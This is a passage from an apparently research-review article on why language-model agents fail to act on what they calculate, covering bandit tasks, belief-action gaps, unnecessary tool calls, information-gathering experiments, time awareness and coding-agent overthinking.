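A balance taken partway through a run can also mislead, because buying stock lowers cash long before it brings in sales. Pan and colleagues tested this by saving runs of Qwen 3.8 Max, continuing each saved state in several ways, and keeping the most promising versions. The final result was $93,111 when they chose every day and $108,878 when they chose every five days. They tried each interval only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

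An evaluator could use the same save-and-continue method to measure directly how much acting late hurts the outcome. They could return DeepSeek V4 Pro to the moment of its first permit warning, make it apply for the permit then, and let the run continue.

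## Small decisions where the right action is known

Researchers can avoid much of the ambiguity of a simulated business by testing smaller decisions, such as choosing one of five buttons, moving across a grid or playing a game with two possible actions. They can calculate the right action and compare it with the model's conclusion and its actual choice. In several of these tasks, models worked out the right action and then took a different one. But in the best-known task, their mistake was exploring too little, which is nearly the opposite of stalling.

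### Choosing between options with unknown payoffs

In a bandit task, an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose rewards vary by chance, without knowing each option's average reward. It has to balance trying other options against returning to the one that has given the best rewards so far.

The upper-confidence-bound rule gives every option a score and picks the highest. The score is the option's average payoff so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the agent tries the option more often. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, give worked examples that use this version:

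score = average payoff + √(1 / number of tries)

Suppose an agent has made 14 choices between three buttons:

| Button | Tries | Average payoff | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 9 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Green | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Blue | 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

A greedy agent presses red, which has given the best rewards so far. An agent following the rule presses blue, because one poor result is weak evidence about blue. If blue now gives 0.20, its score falls to 0.86 and the agent moves on to green. If green gives 0.50 twice, its score falls to 0.91 and the agent goes back to red. An option the agent has never tried has an infinite score, so the agent tries every option once before it repeats any.

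In a bandit task, every press both earns a payoff and provides information, so there are no separate analysis calls. An agent can't stall in this task, but it can commit to one option too early.

### The right calculation and the wrong button

Schmied and colleagues tested Gemma 2 27B, an open model that Google released in 2024. They told it to write out the upper-confidence-bound rule, calculate the scores and act on them. The model did this in 64 bandit tasks of 50 choices each.

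The model was counted as "knowing" the right action if the option with the highest score in its calculation also had the highest true score. Small arithmetic errors did not count against it. To measure "doing", each of its choices was classed as optimal if it had the highest score of all the options, greedy if it had the highest score only among those already tried, and "other" if it was neither.

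The model calculated correctly about nine times in ten (87% in the main text, 89% in the appendix). When its calculation was correct, it made the greedy choice 64% of the time and the optimal choice only 24% of the time. These percentages are calculated from the breakdown in the conference version of Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), where 58.1% of all choices followed a correct calculation but were greedy, 21.6% followed one and were optimal, and 10.6% followed one and were neither, for a total of 90.3%.

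Under these definitions, a choice can count as greedy only while some option remains untried, because once the agent has tried every option, the best one it has tried is also the best overall. So in more than half of its choices, the model correctly identified an untried option as the one to pick but picked one it had already tried. Knowing the right action was probably easy in these cases, since the model only had to notice that it had never tried the option.

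Another experiment by Schmied and colleagues supports this reading. When they made Gemma 2 27B try every option once at the start, it came close to matching the rule. Without this requirement, it tried only about 65% of the options when there were ten and 45% when there were twenty.

The smallest model tested, Gemma 2 2B, had a different problem. It tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in its history, even when that action earned low rewards. An agent with dozens of forecasts in its history might run another for the same reason, but this is speculation, and Gemma 2 27B mostly did not show this tendency.

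Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the 2B and 9B models, rewarding reasoning that led to higher payoffs. After training, both models came closer to the payoff from always choosing the best option. With ten options available, the 2B model had tried 40% of them before training and tried about half afterward. An extra reward for trying something new raised this to 70%. They conclude that training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but their 2025 paper supports this only indirectly, because it measures knowing and doing in the 27B model, which did not receive this training.

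### Later bandit evidence

In *PaperGuide*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) reused the test with three options to evaluate an agent trained to answer questions about scientific papers. Before this training, the model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reasoned correctly in only 13.7% of its choices and acted correctly in 41.6% of those. After the training, those figures rose to 16.5% and 50.3%.

Most of the failure here came from not knowing the right action. A random guess would identify the best of three options a third of the time, so 13.7% suggests that many calculations were missing or unreadable. The untrained model's 41.6% is also not far above the expected score for random choices.

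Wang and colleagues tried to stop small models that search scientific papers from repeating failed searches or searching on after they have found enough evidence, which is much closer to stalling. Their trained agent, which drafts a plan before it starts, made 31.3% fewer tool calls than an agent with ordinary fine-tuning and gave slightly more correct answers. They attribute the excess searching to the same knowing-doing gap that Schmied and colleagues found. But the agent in the bandit task gathers too little information and the search agent gathers too much, so the bandit result does not explain the searching.

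It is also unclear how much reward an agent loses by choosing greedily. With twenty options and only 50 choices, the upper-confidence-bound rule uses 40% of its choices to try each option once, and the larger Gemma models did better than the rule. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen et al. (2026) found that agents trained to imitate the rule learned to outperform it by exploring less. An agent that is told to follow the rule but departs from it still fails to do what it calculated, but it does not necessarily earn less. Deb and Krishnan similarly object that existing evidence for the knowing-doing gap does not show what a correct inference was worth.

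Committing early can also be a mistake, though. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents spent 50 rounds choosing which of two other agents to give a task to. They usually settled on one within the first few rounds and kept choosing it, and in many runs it was the worse one.

A model can act on its decision to explore and still explore poorly. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tested models that choose which experiments to run next. The models said they would explore and tried to, but they chose experiments that produced little new information. The paper calls this an "intention-ability gap". Giving the models statistical measures of uncertainty helped, but telling them to follow through on their plans presumably would not have.

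*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) offers another explanation, which is that language models are bad at choosing at random. When the best strategy is random, such as pressing red 70% of the time and blue 30%, a model can work out those probabilities and still fail to follow them. This may explain some knowing-doing gaps, but not the one in Gemma 2 27B, because the upper-confidence-bound rule requires no random choice once one option has the highest score.

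### Splitting a bad move into two parts

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons for a bad move. The agent may not know enough about its situation, or it may know enough and still choose badly.

Okcu and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, as an agent in a 9-by-9 grid. The agent has to pick up a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it sees the whole grid and whether it has the key, reasons in writing and moves one cell. The researchers analysed 3,194 moves from 200 runs.

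To estimate what the agent believed about its situation, they used probes that read its position and the state of the key and door from the model's internal activity. They used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate, from the moves the agent chose, how much it valued each situation.

To see how the split works, suppose an agent's belief gives a 60% chance that it is in cell 1 and a 40% chance that it is in cell 2. The moves have these values:

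| | In cell 1 | In cell 2 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move up | 5 | 2 | 3.8 |
| Move right | 1 | 6 | 3.0 |

If the agent moves right, it gives up 0.8 compared with the best move given what it believes. Okcu and colleagues call this loss the belief-action gap. An agent that knew its cell would move up in cell 1 and right in cell 2, for an expected value of 5.4. That is 1.6 more than it can expect without knowing, so 1.6 is the value of perfect information about its situation. The two parts add up to the agent's total expected loss, or regret:

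regret = belief-action gap + value of perfect information

2.4 = 0.8 + 1.6

An agent that keeps making analysis calls has reason to act when the gap is large and to keep looking when the value of information is large.

Okcu and colleagues compared the moves that the model made after reasoning with those it made when they forced it to answer at once:

| Average over all moves | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
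|---|---|---|
| Regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |

Reasoning reduced the belief-action gap by 43%. A clearer picture of the agent's position does not explain this, because the probe placed it within one cell of its true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning and only 60.8% of the time afterwards. Total regret fell by much less than the gap because the value of perfect information rose.

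That increase means the probe's reading became less certain. It doesn't mean that the agent needed to look again, since it could see the whole grid throughout. By the end of the model's reasoning, its internal activity may have had more to do with the next move than with the agent's position.

The fall in the gap is also less certain than it looks. The estimated values predicted only 29.2% of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing. Okcu and colleagues estimated the two sets of values separately. If the later set describes the agent's choices better, those choices will look more consistent even if the agent used its beliefs no better than before.

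There is more direct evidence that the model had useful information it did not act on. In three cases where the agent walked into a wall, it correctly said the way was blocked when asked separately. In a related test with four rooms, the same internal activity predicted the best move 96.0% of the time and the agent's actual move only 45.4% of the time. Part of that difference is expected, because the best move depends only on the map and the agent's moves include some randomness.

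### When the choice settles

Okcu and colleagues also looked at when the agent settled on a move. They interrupted its reasoning at up to 80 points per move, forced it to answer and recorded how likely it was to choose each direction. They defined the commitment point as the moment after which its preferred move never changed.

Over 1,276 moves, the median commitment point came 49% of the way through the reasoning. After its choice had settled, the model produced a median of 524 more tokens (words or parts of words) and used words related to checking almost four times as often as before.

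The commitment point is visible only in hindsight, so the second half is not necessarily stalling. Before that point, the agent changed its preferred move six times on average. Even when it assigned a probability above 90% to the move it eventually made, its preference still changed at least once more 8.9% of the time, so an agent that stopped as soon as it became confident would sometimes stop too early.

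The value of the extra reasoning depends on how often a change of mind improved the move. In a smaller set of 46 moves, the agent changed its preference 682 times. It switched from a worse move to a best one 182 times and from a best move to a worse one 161 times. The other changes did not affect whether its preferred move was among the best. If late changes of mind were no more useful than these, the agent gained very little by continuing to reason after it reached 90% confidence.

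A long trace was not a good sign of wasted reasoning either. In the shortest quarter of the traces, the choice settled 32% of the way through, compared with 60% in the longest quarter. The model seems to have reasoned longer partly because its choice took longer to settle.

The model rarely changed its decision because it had corrected a factual error. Okcu and colleagues asked it six questions about its surroundings at each point, such as whether there was a wall to its left. Only 14 of the 682 changes in decision coincided with any answer becoming right or wrong. An evaluator who checked only whether the model had its facts right would miss most of what changed its decisions.

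### What moves the choice

To find out what causes the model to choose a move, Okcu and colleagues changed its reasoning and forced it to answer. In one experiment, they gave the model the grid from one situation and the beginning of its reasoning from another, in which it had made a different move. The model gave the move that matched the reasoning a probability of 60% to 67%, and the move it had originally made on that grid only 13% to 17%.

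Adding one sentence claiming that the model's second choice was the correct move often made the model switch. When its probability for the move it would otherwise have ended up making was below 70%, it switched every time. When that probability was 95% or more, it still switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed its choice in only 9.6% of cases.

The written reasoning therefore affects what the agent does. This suggests that a short reminder could get a hesitant agent to act, but a sentence recommending a bad action would work about as well. In these tests, the sentence always recommended a move the model would not otherwise have made.

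Editing the model's internal activity had much less effect. Okcu and colleagues found a place in the model where they could measure fairly accurately how decided it was. When they added a signal associated with a particular move there, the model switched to that move 3.6% of the time, no more often than with a random signal of the same strength. When they replaced all the activity there with activity from another situation, the model switched to the intended move 20.8% of the time.

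These edits show that a researcher may be able to read information in a model without being able to control the model through it. The model may still use the information, since the edits covered only certain layers and types of change, and Okcu and colleagues had no edit known to work on this model for comparison.

### Beliefs and payoffs in games

Okcu and colleagues had to infer what the agent valued. In a game with known payoffs, researchers can instead measure the loss in points. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) did this in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* with three open models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b.

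In the simplest game, the model and an opponent each choose A or B at the same time. The model receives the payoffs and all past moves, but not the fixed probability with which the opponent chooses A. Suppose that probability is 70%. Choosing A gives the model 6 points if the opponent chooses A and 2 if the opponent chooses B, while choosing B gives it 3 and 7. Then A averages 4.8 points and B averages 4.2, so the model should choose A.

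Sobotka and colleagues used probes to read the model's estimate of the opponent's habits and calculated the best action for that estimate. In about 95% of games, this action was worth more than the model's own play. This percentage exaggerates the problem because they compared the best action with the model's full set of action probabilities, so a model that chose the best action 99% of the time would still count as having room to improve. They report that the conclusion holds when they use only the model's most likely action.

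Llama 3.1 70B achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over choosing at random. If it had acted on the estimate the probe read, it would have gained 96.2% of the remaining improvement.

Some of this loss came from misjudging payoffs rather than from failing to use beliefs. The payoffs were random numbers, so in about half of the games one action was better whatever the opponent did. In the example that Sobotka and colleagues print, B has a higher payoff than A against either move. A model that chooses wrongly in such a game has misjudged the payoffs, because the better action doesn't depend on what the opponent will do.

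Some of the errors occurred because the models favoured the action labelled A. They often gave A a probability above 90% when it was the better action, but they were much less likely to choose B when B was better. They still favoured A when Sobotka and colleagues changed the order of the options. Evaluators measuring hesitation should therefore vary the names of the actions, in case a model avoids one because of its label.

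Including the model's own estimate in the prompt reduced its preference for A, but did not reliably increase its payoffs. Repeating an agent's conclusion to it may not be enough to make it act better on its analysis.

The models in these tests had to answer with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning, so the results may be weak evidence about agents that reason first. Newer models also do better. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between belief and action mostly disappeared in games with two actions, but it came back in games with three.

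### From small decisions to long runs

Researchers train a probe by giving it the right answers, so it can find information in a model even if the model doesn't use it. Sobotka and colleagues reply that their probes are so simple that any later part of the model could read the same information in its first step. By their definition, a model has a belief-action gap if it could use the information but doesn't, whatever the mechanism.

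The reply is reasonable, but "belief" then means little more than available information. A predictor trained only on the game history predicted the opponent's habits nearly as well as the probe did, so the probe may have been picking up something close to a count of past moves rather than a conclusion the model had reached. The models also played worse than they could have by acting on their own stated estimates, which is stronger evidence.

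Written reasoning has the opposite weakness, because it can leave out a choice the model has already settled on. Okcu and colleagues found 753 moves in which the agent clearly stated its choice. In nearly all of them, its preference had settled before it stated the choice, by a median of 523 tokens. A reader of the trace would think the agent was still deliberating after its preference had stopped changing.

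None of these tasks includes a long series of forecasts or a deadline. The grid agent's reasoning took no time in the task and gave it no new information about the grid. The grid results are therefore better evidence about reasoning before a single step than about an agent running its forty-fifth forecast.

Sobotka and colleagues' result on how models respond to new evidence may be the most relevant to long runs. They compared how a model's beliefs changed after each move with the changes that probability theory requires. The two matched fairly well early in a game. By the tenth round of the two-action game, the correlation between them had fallen to less than half its starting value, and Llama 3.1 70B was adjusting its beliefs too little. An agent with this problem could run a useful forecast every month and still react too late, because each new result would hardly change its view.

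## Experiments on when agents stop looking and act

An agent that weighs new evidence correctly still has to decide when it has enough. Several research groups have tested this decision by varying what agents give up to get information, how useful the information is, or how quickly it goes out of date. They found that some agents check too much and others too little, sometimes in the same task. None of these experiments combines a long run of forecasts with a deadline. The two most similar to using a forecasting tool are a study of repeated noisy measurements and one in which agents could simulate an action before taking it.

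### Measuring the same thing again

Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, had five language models search for the best protein variant in a simulated laboratory. There are 160,000 variants, and the agent can make 60 measurements, four in each of 15 rounds. It can use each one to test a new variant or to retest an earlier one. Measurement noise has a standard deviation of 7.3% of the true value. At the end the agent names one variant and is scored on that variant's true value. The best possible score is 8.76.

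Repeat measurements of a variant have independent errors, so averaging them reduces the noise. For a variant with a value of 8, a single reading has a standard deviation of about 0.58, and averaging four readings halves that. Repeating measurements helps only if the leading variants are close in value. On an artificial set of values that Karim and Keon call the grid, the ten best variants lie within a third of a standard deviation of each other, so some repeats are worthwhile. On data from a real protein, GB1, the ten best are spread over about three standard deviations, and one reading usually puts them in the right order.

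| | Grid: repeats | Grid: final score | GB1: repeats | GB1: final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Simple fixed rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

The fixed rule tries small changes to its best variant so far and repeats that variant a set number of times per round. Karim and Keon chose the number of repeats that worked best on each set of values, which gives the rule a slight advantage over the models.

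On the grid, repeating too much and repeating too little hurt results about equally. On GB1, extreme repetition made results much worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 measured an average of only 3.9 and 2.4 different variants there, out of a possible 60. The three models that repeated most also stalled when the readings were exact, using between half and nearly all of their measurements on repeats that could add no information.

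Karim and Keon tested three aids on these models. A running summary of past readings and a note on how the values were constructed each changed the share of repeated measurements by at most five percentage points. A list of ten untried variants sharply reduced that share in all three models. On GB1, the list also raised the final scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 by more than three points. Karim and Keon conclude that the models repeat measurements because they run out of new variants worth trying.

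The simulator's rules may have encouraged this. About 93% of variants don't work, and the simulator rejects orders for them. It never rejects a repeat order for a variant that has worked, so repeating one is a safe way to fill a slot. An agent in a simulated business might likewise run another forecast because it has no specific action in mind. If so, a list of possible actions might help it more than an instruction to be decisive, though nobody has tested this in EnterpriseArena.

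Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem on the grid, where 78% of its final choices were variants it had measured only once. Karim and Keon replayed its runs, using the last round to measure its leading variants again, but this recovered only about a quarter of what it had lost by choosing the wrong one. Longer reasoning did not help either, although the model sometimes wrote more than 16,000 tokens before a single round.

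The agents had no tools, and each measurement used up a slot but took no time. The study is therefore direct evidence about repeated checking under a fixed budget, but weaker evidence about missing a deadline.

### A simulator that rarely helped

An agent can also ignore a good forecast or use it badly. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that accept images as well as text. The models had to cross a frozen lake, find their way through a house, control a robot arm and solve a box-pushing puzzle. Before any move, the agent could use a simulator to see what the move would do. The simulator was a copy of the task itself, so its predictions were accurate. This experiment is the most relevant here to forecasting tools, because bad forecasts cannot explain the failures.

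Access to the simulator lowered the average success rate for six models, left it unchanged for one, and raised it by one or two percentage points for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Use of the simulator ranged from 7% of runs for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to almost every run for Llama-4-Maverick, which also had the largest fall in success, from 35% to 27%. When Qian and colleagues forced the models to simulate before acting, results got worse still.

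According to the study's summary, some agents used simulation in fewer than 1% of cases. That figure comes from a separate test with questions about pictures, where the simulator was a video generator that sometimes produced confusing output. GPT-5 never used the generator, which may have been sensible, since access to it changed the models' average accuracy by at most about one percentage point.

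Qian and colleagues also report that agents misused the simulator's predictions about 15% of the time. In the tasks that required action, agents often planned repeatedly without making progress, and runs with more simulator calls succeeded less often. Task difficulty probably explains some of that correlation, because an agent has more reason to simulate when it is stuck.

Simulating uses up steps, which may explain part of the loss. In the procedure that Qian and colleagues set out, each simulation counts toward the agent's step limit, just as a real move does. An agent that simulates every move once has only half its steps left for moving, so it could run out of steps and fail even if it understood every prediction.

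Agents also tended to ask the simulator to confirm a single guess instead of comparing several. The Qwen3.5-397B agent in EnterpriseArena made a similar mistake by forecasting only with positive growth rates. Qian and colleagues suggest that an agent should simulate several options and compare the results, but they did not test this. The models they used are now old, and newer ones may handle a simulator better.

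### Looking up what the model already knows

Unnecessary tool calls are easier to study when a question has a known answer. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces When2Tool, a set of tasks in arithmetic, factual lookup and following the steps of a program. The arithmetic ranges from adding 20 and 20 to multiplying numbers in the trillions. The six models tested, from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, called tools far more often than they needed to. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, most of which it could have answered without tools.

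Telling models to use tools "only if necessary" changed very little. When Sun and colleagues told them that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly, the models made 0.46 fewer calls per task on average, but they also skipped useful calls, and their accuracy fell by 8.4 percentage points. The drop was largest on hard tasks, where the models needed tools most.

Asking Llama-3.3-70B to think first about whether it needed a tool was meant to improve its decisions, but its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%. This happened because the model wrote that it would call a tool and then failed to produce a valid call.

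Sun and colleagues' own remedy, Probe&Prefill, works in three steps:

1. They make the model answer 900 practice tasks without tools and record which ones it gets wrong. From these results they train a simple probe to predict, from the model's internal activity after it reads a question, whether it will need a tool.
2. On a new task, the probe estimates that probability before the model writes anything.
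3. The system starts the model's reply with a sentence saying either that it can solve the task directly or that it needs a tool. The model continues from there and can still do otherwise.

This reduced calls by 0.48 per task, slightly more than the instruction to use tools sparingly did, and lowered accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points. The reduction was largest on easy tasks and smallest on hard ones. The Llama models partly ignored the opening sentence, so Sun and colleagues had to force the format of their replies to get the full effect.

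Size does not seem to determine how readily a model calls tools. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) includes tasks in which tools are available but not needed. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which are almost the same size, differed by 89 percentage points in accuracy on these tasks. The Llama model tended to call a tool every time.

### Judging that a tool is needed and calling it

Sun and colleagues' probe suggests that a model may contain the right information and still make the wrong decision. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues) looks for the point inside the model where this happens. The researchers tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 4,000 arithmetic problems and 817 factual questions. They counted a model as needing a tool for a question if it got the answer wrong at least once in ten attempts without one.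 By that standard, the models made the wrong decision about using a tool on 27% to 54% of the arithmetic problems and 31% to 42% of the factual questions.

The models made unnecessary tool calls and also missed necessary ones. Qwen3-8B called the calculator without needing it on 38% of the arithmetic problems and failed to call it when needed on 3.5%. Llama-3.2-3B made unnecessary calls on 15% and missed necessary ones on 39%.

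The researchers trained one probe to detect whether the model needed a tool and another to detect whether it was about to call one. Each probe defines a direction in the model's internal activity. In the last layers, just before the model began its reply, the two directions were almost at right angles, so a reading on one gave almost no information about the other. This may be why most of the errors arose between the model's judgment about needing a tool and the call itself. Many of these errors occurred when the first probe's reading was nearly certain, so doubt about whether the tool was needed does not explain them.

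The probe may not show that the model knows when it needs a tool. Long sums look harder than short ones, so the probe may be detecting the length of the problem rather than the model's judgment of its own ability. It worked less well on factual questions, where the wording reveals less about the difficulty. The standard for needing a tool is also strict, since a model that is right nine times out of ten still counts as needing one, even though guessing might be reasonable if the call were expensive.

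To reduce errors, the researchers used the first probe to force or block tool calls. Qwen3-8B's errors fell from 42% to 9% on arithmetic and from 30% to 20% on factual questions. This method bypasses the faulty step without repairing it.

Both probe studies test calculation and lookup, where one tool call gives the answer. Using the same method on a forecasting agent would require examples of forecasts labeled as worth running or not. Those labels are much harder to get, because a forecast's value depends on what the agent already knows and how much time it has left.

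### Settling too early

In the delegation test from *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, an agent has 50 questions to hand out to two helpers, one of which answers correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 all tended to settle early on one helper, often the worse one.

Committing early to one helper makes results more variable in this test, but it barely lowers the average score compared with testing both helpers equally. An agent that always uses the better helper gets 30 correct answers on average, and one that always uses the worse helper gets 25. An agent that picks one at random and never reconsiders therefore averages 27.5, the same as an agent that gives each helper half the questions. Testing is also slow to identify the better helper, which would have the higher score only about seven times in ten after 25 questions each. The loss from committing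 early would be larger over a longer run, or if one helper were much better.

The proposed remedy, MACE, chooses the helper instead of leaving the choice to the model. It scores each helper by combining the expected benefit of consulting it with a bonus for uncertainty, similar to the upper-confidence-bound rule. The score depends on how much the helper's answer differs from the agent's own, how unusual it is among all the helpers, how well the helper has done before and how many rounds have passed. MACE improved results in larger tests with several agents. Models given the same information and asked to balance trying new helpers against using good ones often did worse than random choice.

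This test has little to do with forecasting because, as in a bandit task, every choice is also an action.

### Giving the agent the odds

Calibrate-Then-Act, by Ding and colleagues, leaves the decision to the model. A separate procedure estimates how uncertain the agent should be, and the agent uses that estimate and the stated costs to choose between looking and acting.

For factual questions, where the agent may search for documents once before answering, it works as follows:

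1. The model states how confident it is that it can answer without searching.
2. A correction based on earlier questions converts this into a realistic probability. Before the correction, stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by an average of 62 percentage points. Afterwards, the difference was 3 points.
3. The prompt gives the agent that probability, its usual accuracy after a search and the cost of searching.
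4. The agent compares the two options and either searches or answers.

Searching reduces the reward for a correct answer. Suppose the agent has a 20% chance of being right without a search and a 58% chance with one. If searching halves the reward, the expected reward is 0.29 with a search and 0.20 without one, so the agent should search. If searching leaves only 30% of the reward, the expected reward with a search is about 0.17, so the agent should answer at once.

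Ding and colleagues got their most striking result in a simpler game with three boxes, one of which holds a prize. The agent can check a box, which reduces the reward, or guess. Qwen3-8B followed the best policy in 94% of games when it was given the odds of each box holding the prize, up from 23% without them. Most of this gain must come from the information itself, since nobody can follow the best policy without knowing the odds. Still, the result shows that a small model can compare checking with guessing when it has the numbers. When the model had the odds but did not reason in writing first, it followed the best policy in only 20% of games.

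The gains were much smaller where the odds had to be estimated. Average reward rose from 0.283 to 0.293 on the factual questions, and from 0.229 to 0.240 on a task where the agent had to read a data file of unknown format. In the file task, the agent could run small tests on the format or try its code straight away, and a separate program estimated the format from the file's name.

The file task also shows how training can create a habit of checking. Ding and colleagues trained the model with reinforcement learning, using a reward that included penalties for testing and for running code. The trained model earned a higher reward than the untrained one but always tested before running any code, regardless of the relative penalties. When the estimates were in the prompt during training, it learned to try the code first in some cases where the penalty for doing so was low, and its reward rose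 from 0.259 to 0.268.

These are search and coding tasks, but the method could also apply to forecasting. An agent managing stock would need to know the probability of a shortage, the accuracy of its forecasting tool and the cost of delay. Ding and colleagues' discount reduces the reward by the same proportion with each extra look, so it does not capture a deadline after which an action is useless.

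### Agents that try to explore and fail

The remedies so far assume that the agent has the right information but fails to use it, or that it lacks a number it needs. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* gives a different explanation. In its tests, five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose experiments from seven chemical and biological datasets. The models mentioned exploring in 92% of their written reasoning. But when they expressed a stronger intention to explore, they did not pick experiments that were more unusual or further from those they had already seen.

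The researchers do not regard this as a knowing-doing gap, because the models picked the kinds of candidates that their reasoning favoured (the correlation was 0.76). But these candidates were close to ones already in the prompt, a pattern the researchers call "context-stickiness". Explicitly instructing the models to explore did not change any of the measures of exploration, which fits the researchers' view that the models lacked the ability to explore.

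The researchers also gave the models a statistical tool that predicts how well each experiment will turn out and how uncertain that prediction is. With the tool, the models explored more but did not reliably get better final results, which is relevant to agents that run forecasts. When the researchers also removed the past results from the prompt, so that the model could use them only through the tool, it explored about as much as a standard statistical method. The tool itself may explain some of that change, since a model that cannot see the data has to rely on the tool's recommendations, which can favour uncertain options.

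The disagreement with Schmied and colleagues' bandit study may come from differences between the tasks. Once Gemma 2 27B had finished its calculation, the right button was the one with the highest score. But a model that decides to explore must still choose which of up to 159,129 candidates to test. A finance agent could fail in either way. It might calculate that it must request funds this month and then not request them, or it might intend to raise money early but not know what counts as early. Telling it to follow its own conclusion could help only in the first case.

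The models in this study also reacted too strongly to new data, while Llama 3.1 70B in Sobotka and colleagues' games came to react too weakly. There is probably no general rule for how language models respond to new evidence.

### Knowing how much time has passed

An agent needs to know how old its information is to decide whether to check it again. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested this with conversations in which an agent had already looked something up and the user then asked a related question. They varied how much time passed before the question, and the subjects ranged from stock prices to published regulations. At least five people judged each case, and the researchers kept 3,016 cases in which the judges clearly preferred either a new lookup or a direct answer.

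None of the 18 models agreed with people more than 65% of the time, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. Without timestamps, the best score was just over 55%. Adding timestamps made most models call tools more often, whether or not people wanted a new lookup. The models also made more calls in longer conversations, which suggests that they used the number of messages as a rough measure of time. The Qwen3 models' written reasoning mentioned a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases.

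Some small models seemed to check by reflex. In a quarter of cases, Qwen3-1.7B concluded that it could answer directly and then called a tool anyway. Versions with 8 billion parameters or more did this only about 2% of the time.

Reminding models to be aware of elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most other models. Training on the human preferences worked best, producing large gains in open models on scenarios outside the training data. Cheng and colleagues trained only models with up to 8 billion parameters.

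These results apply to forecasts as well as lookups, since both go out of date. In EnterpriseArena, GPT-5.4 made the mistake of relying on an old cash balance. An agent makes the opposite mistake when it reruns a forecast on unchanged data.

Some newer agents can work for close to a requested time, at least when they have a clock. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents to work on 222 tasks for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%. When the requested time was 16 times longer, Astra worked about 12 times longer on the same task and Fable 1.9 times longer. Fable mostly stopped when it considered the task finished.

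Keeping to the requested time was not always useful. Of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent rechecked earlier work in 74 and deliberately slept after apparently finishing in 14. Requesting the longest time instead of the shortest improved the score on only about a quarter of tasks. A reader of the traces alone might mistake the rechecking for the model stalling, but the instruction to keep working had caused much of it.

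The agents were worse at predicting how long a task would take. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates were typically about three times too high, and the other two agents' estimates were 30% to 40% too high. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) gives some reasons why agents find this difficult, including slow tools, repeated attempts and debugging. Sol's estimates of how long it had already worked were much more accurate when its record contained timestamps and similar clues. They were off by only 7% with those clues, but by a factor of more than five without them.

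An agent needs these abilities when the situation changes while it thinks, as in *Gaia2*. *Words to World* (2026) describes a simulated home where this also happens. An agent there may have to let a device run for a set time, check the conditions again, and cancel a planned action that has become unsafe. Agents sometimes scheduled actions that did not produce the required effect in time.

Suppose an agent in such an environment has ten minutes before it must act, and each forecast takes three minutes, so it has time for three. An agent with Sol's bias would expect each forecast to take nine minutes, so it would run one and act early. Overestimating how long its analysis will take would therefore make an agent less likely to act too late. An agent that does act too late in these conditions more likely has another problem, such as not checking the clock or not knowing how long its action takes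 to work.

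## Coding agents that plan instead of acting

Researchers have many more traces of agents writing software than of agents running businesses. In a typical benchmark task, an agent receives a program and a description of a bug. It searches and reads the files, edits them and runs tests. It succeeds if its final code passes a separate set of tests. Reading a file or running a test is an analysis call, while editing a file is a state-changing action.

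The program does not change while the agent reads, so the only deadline is the limit on the agent's steps or spending. Stalling in these tests mostly wastes money, and it becomes analysis without action only if the agent reaches the limit before making a fix. Coding agents waste many calls, but traces from 2026 suggest that when capable ones fail, it is usually because they made the wrong edit.

### The overthinking score

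In the best-known early study, from February 2025, Cuadron and colleagues tested 19 models in the same harness on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. They report 4,018 traces in the summary but 3,908 in the results section.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as judge. It read each trace and gave it an overthinking score from 0 to 10, without knowing whether the agent had solved the problem. Scores up to 3 mean that the agent kept interacting with its environment, and scores of 8 or more mean that it relied entirely on its own reasoning. The judge's instructions left out the word "overthinking", in case the judge applied its own definition. They described three patterns, with an example of each in which the agent has just received an error about the indentation of line 10:

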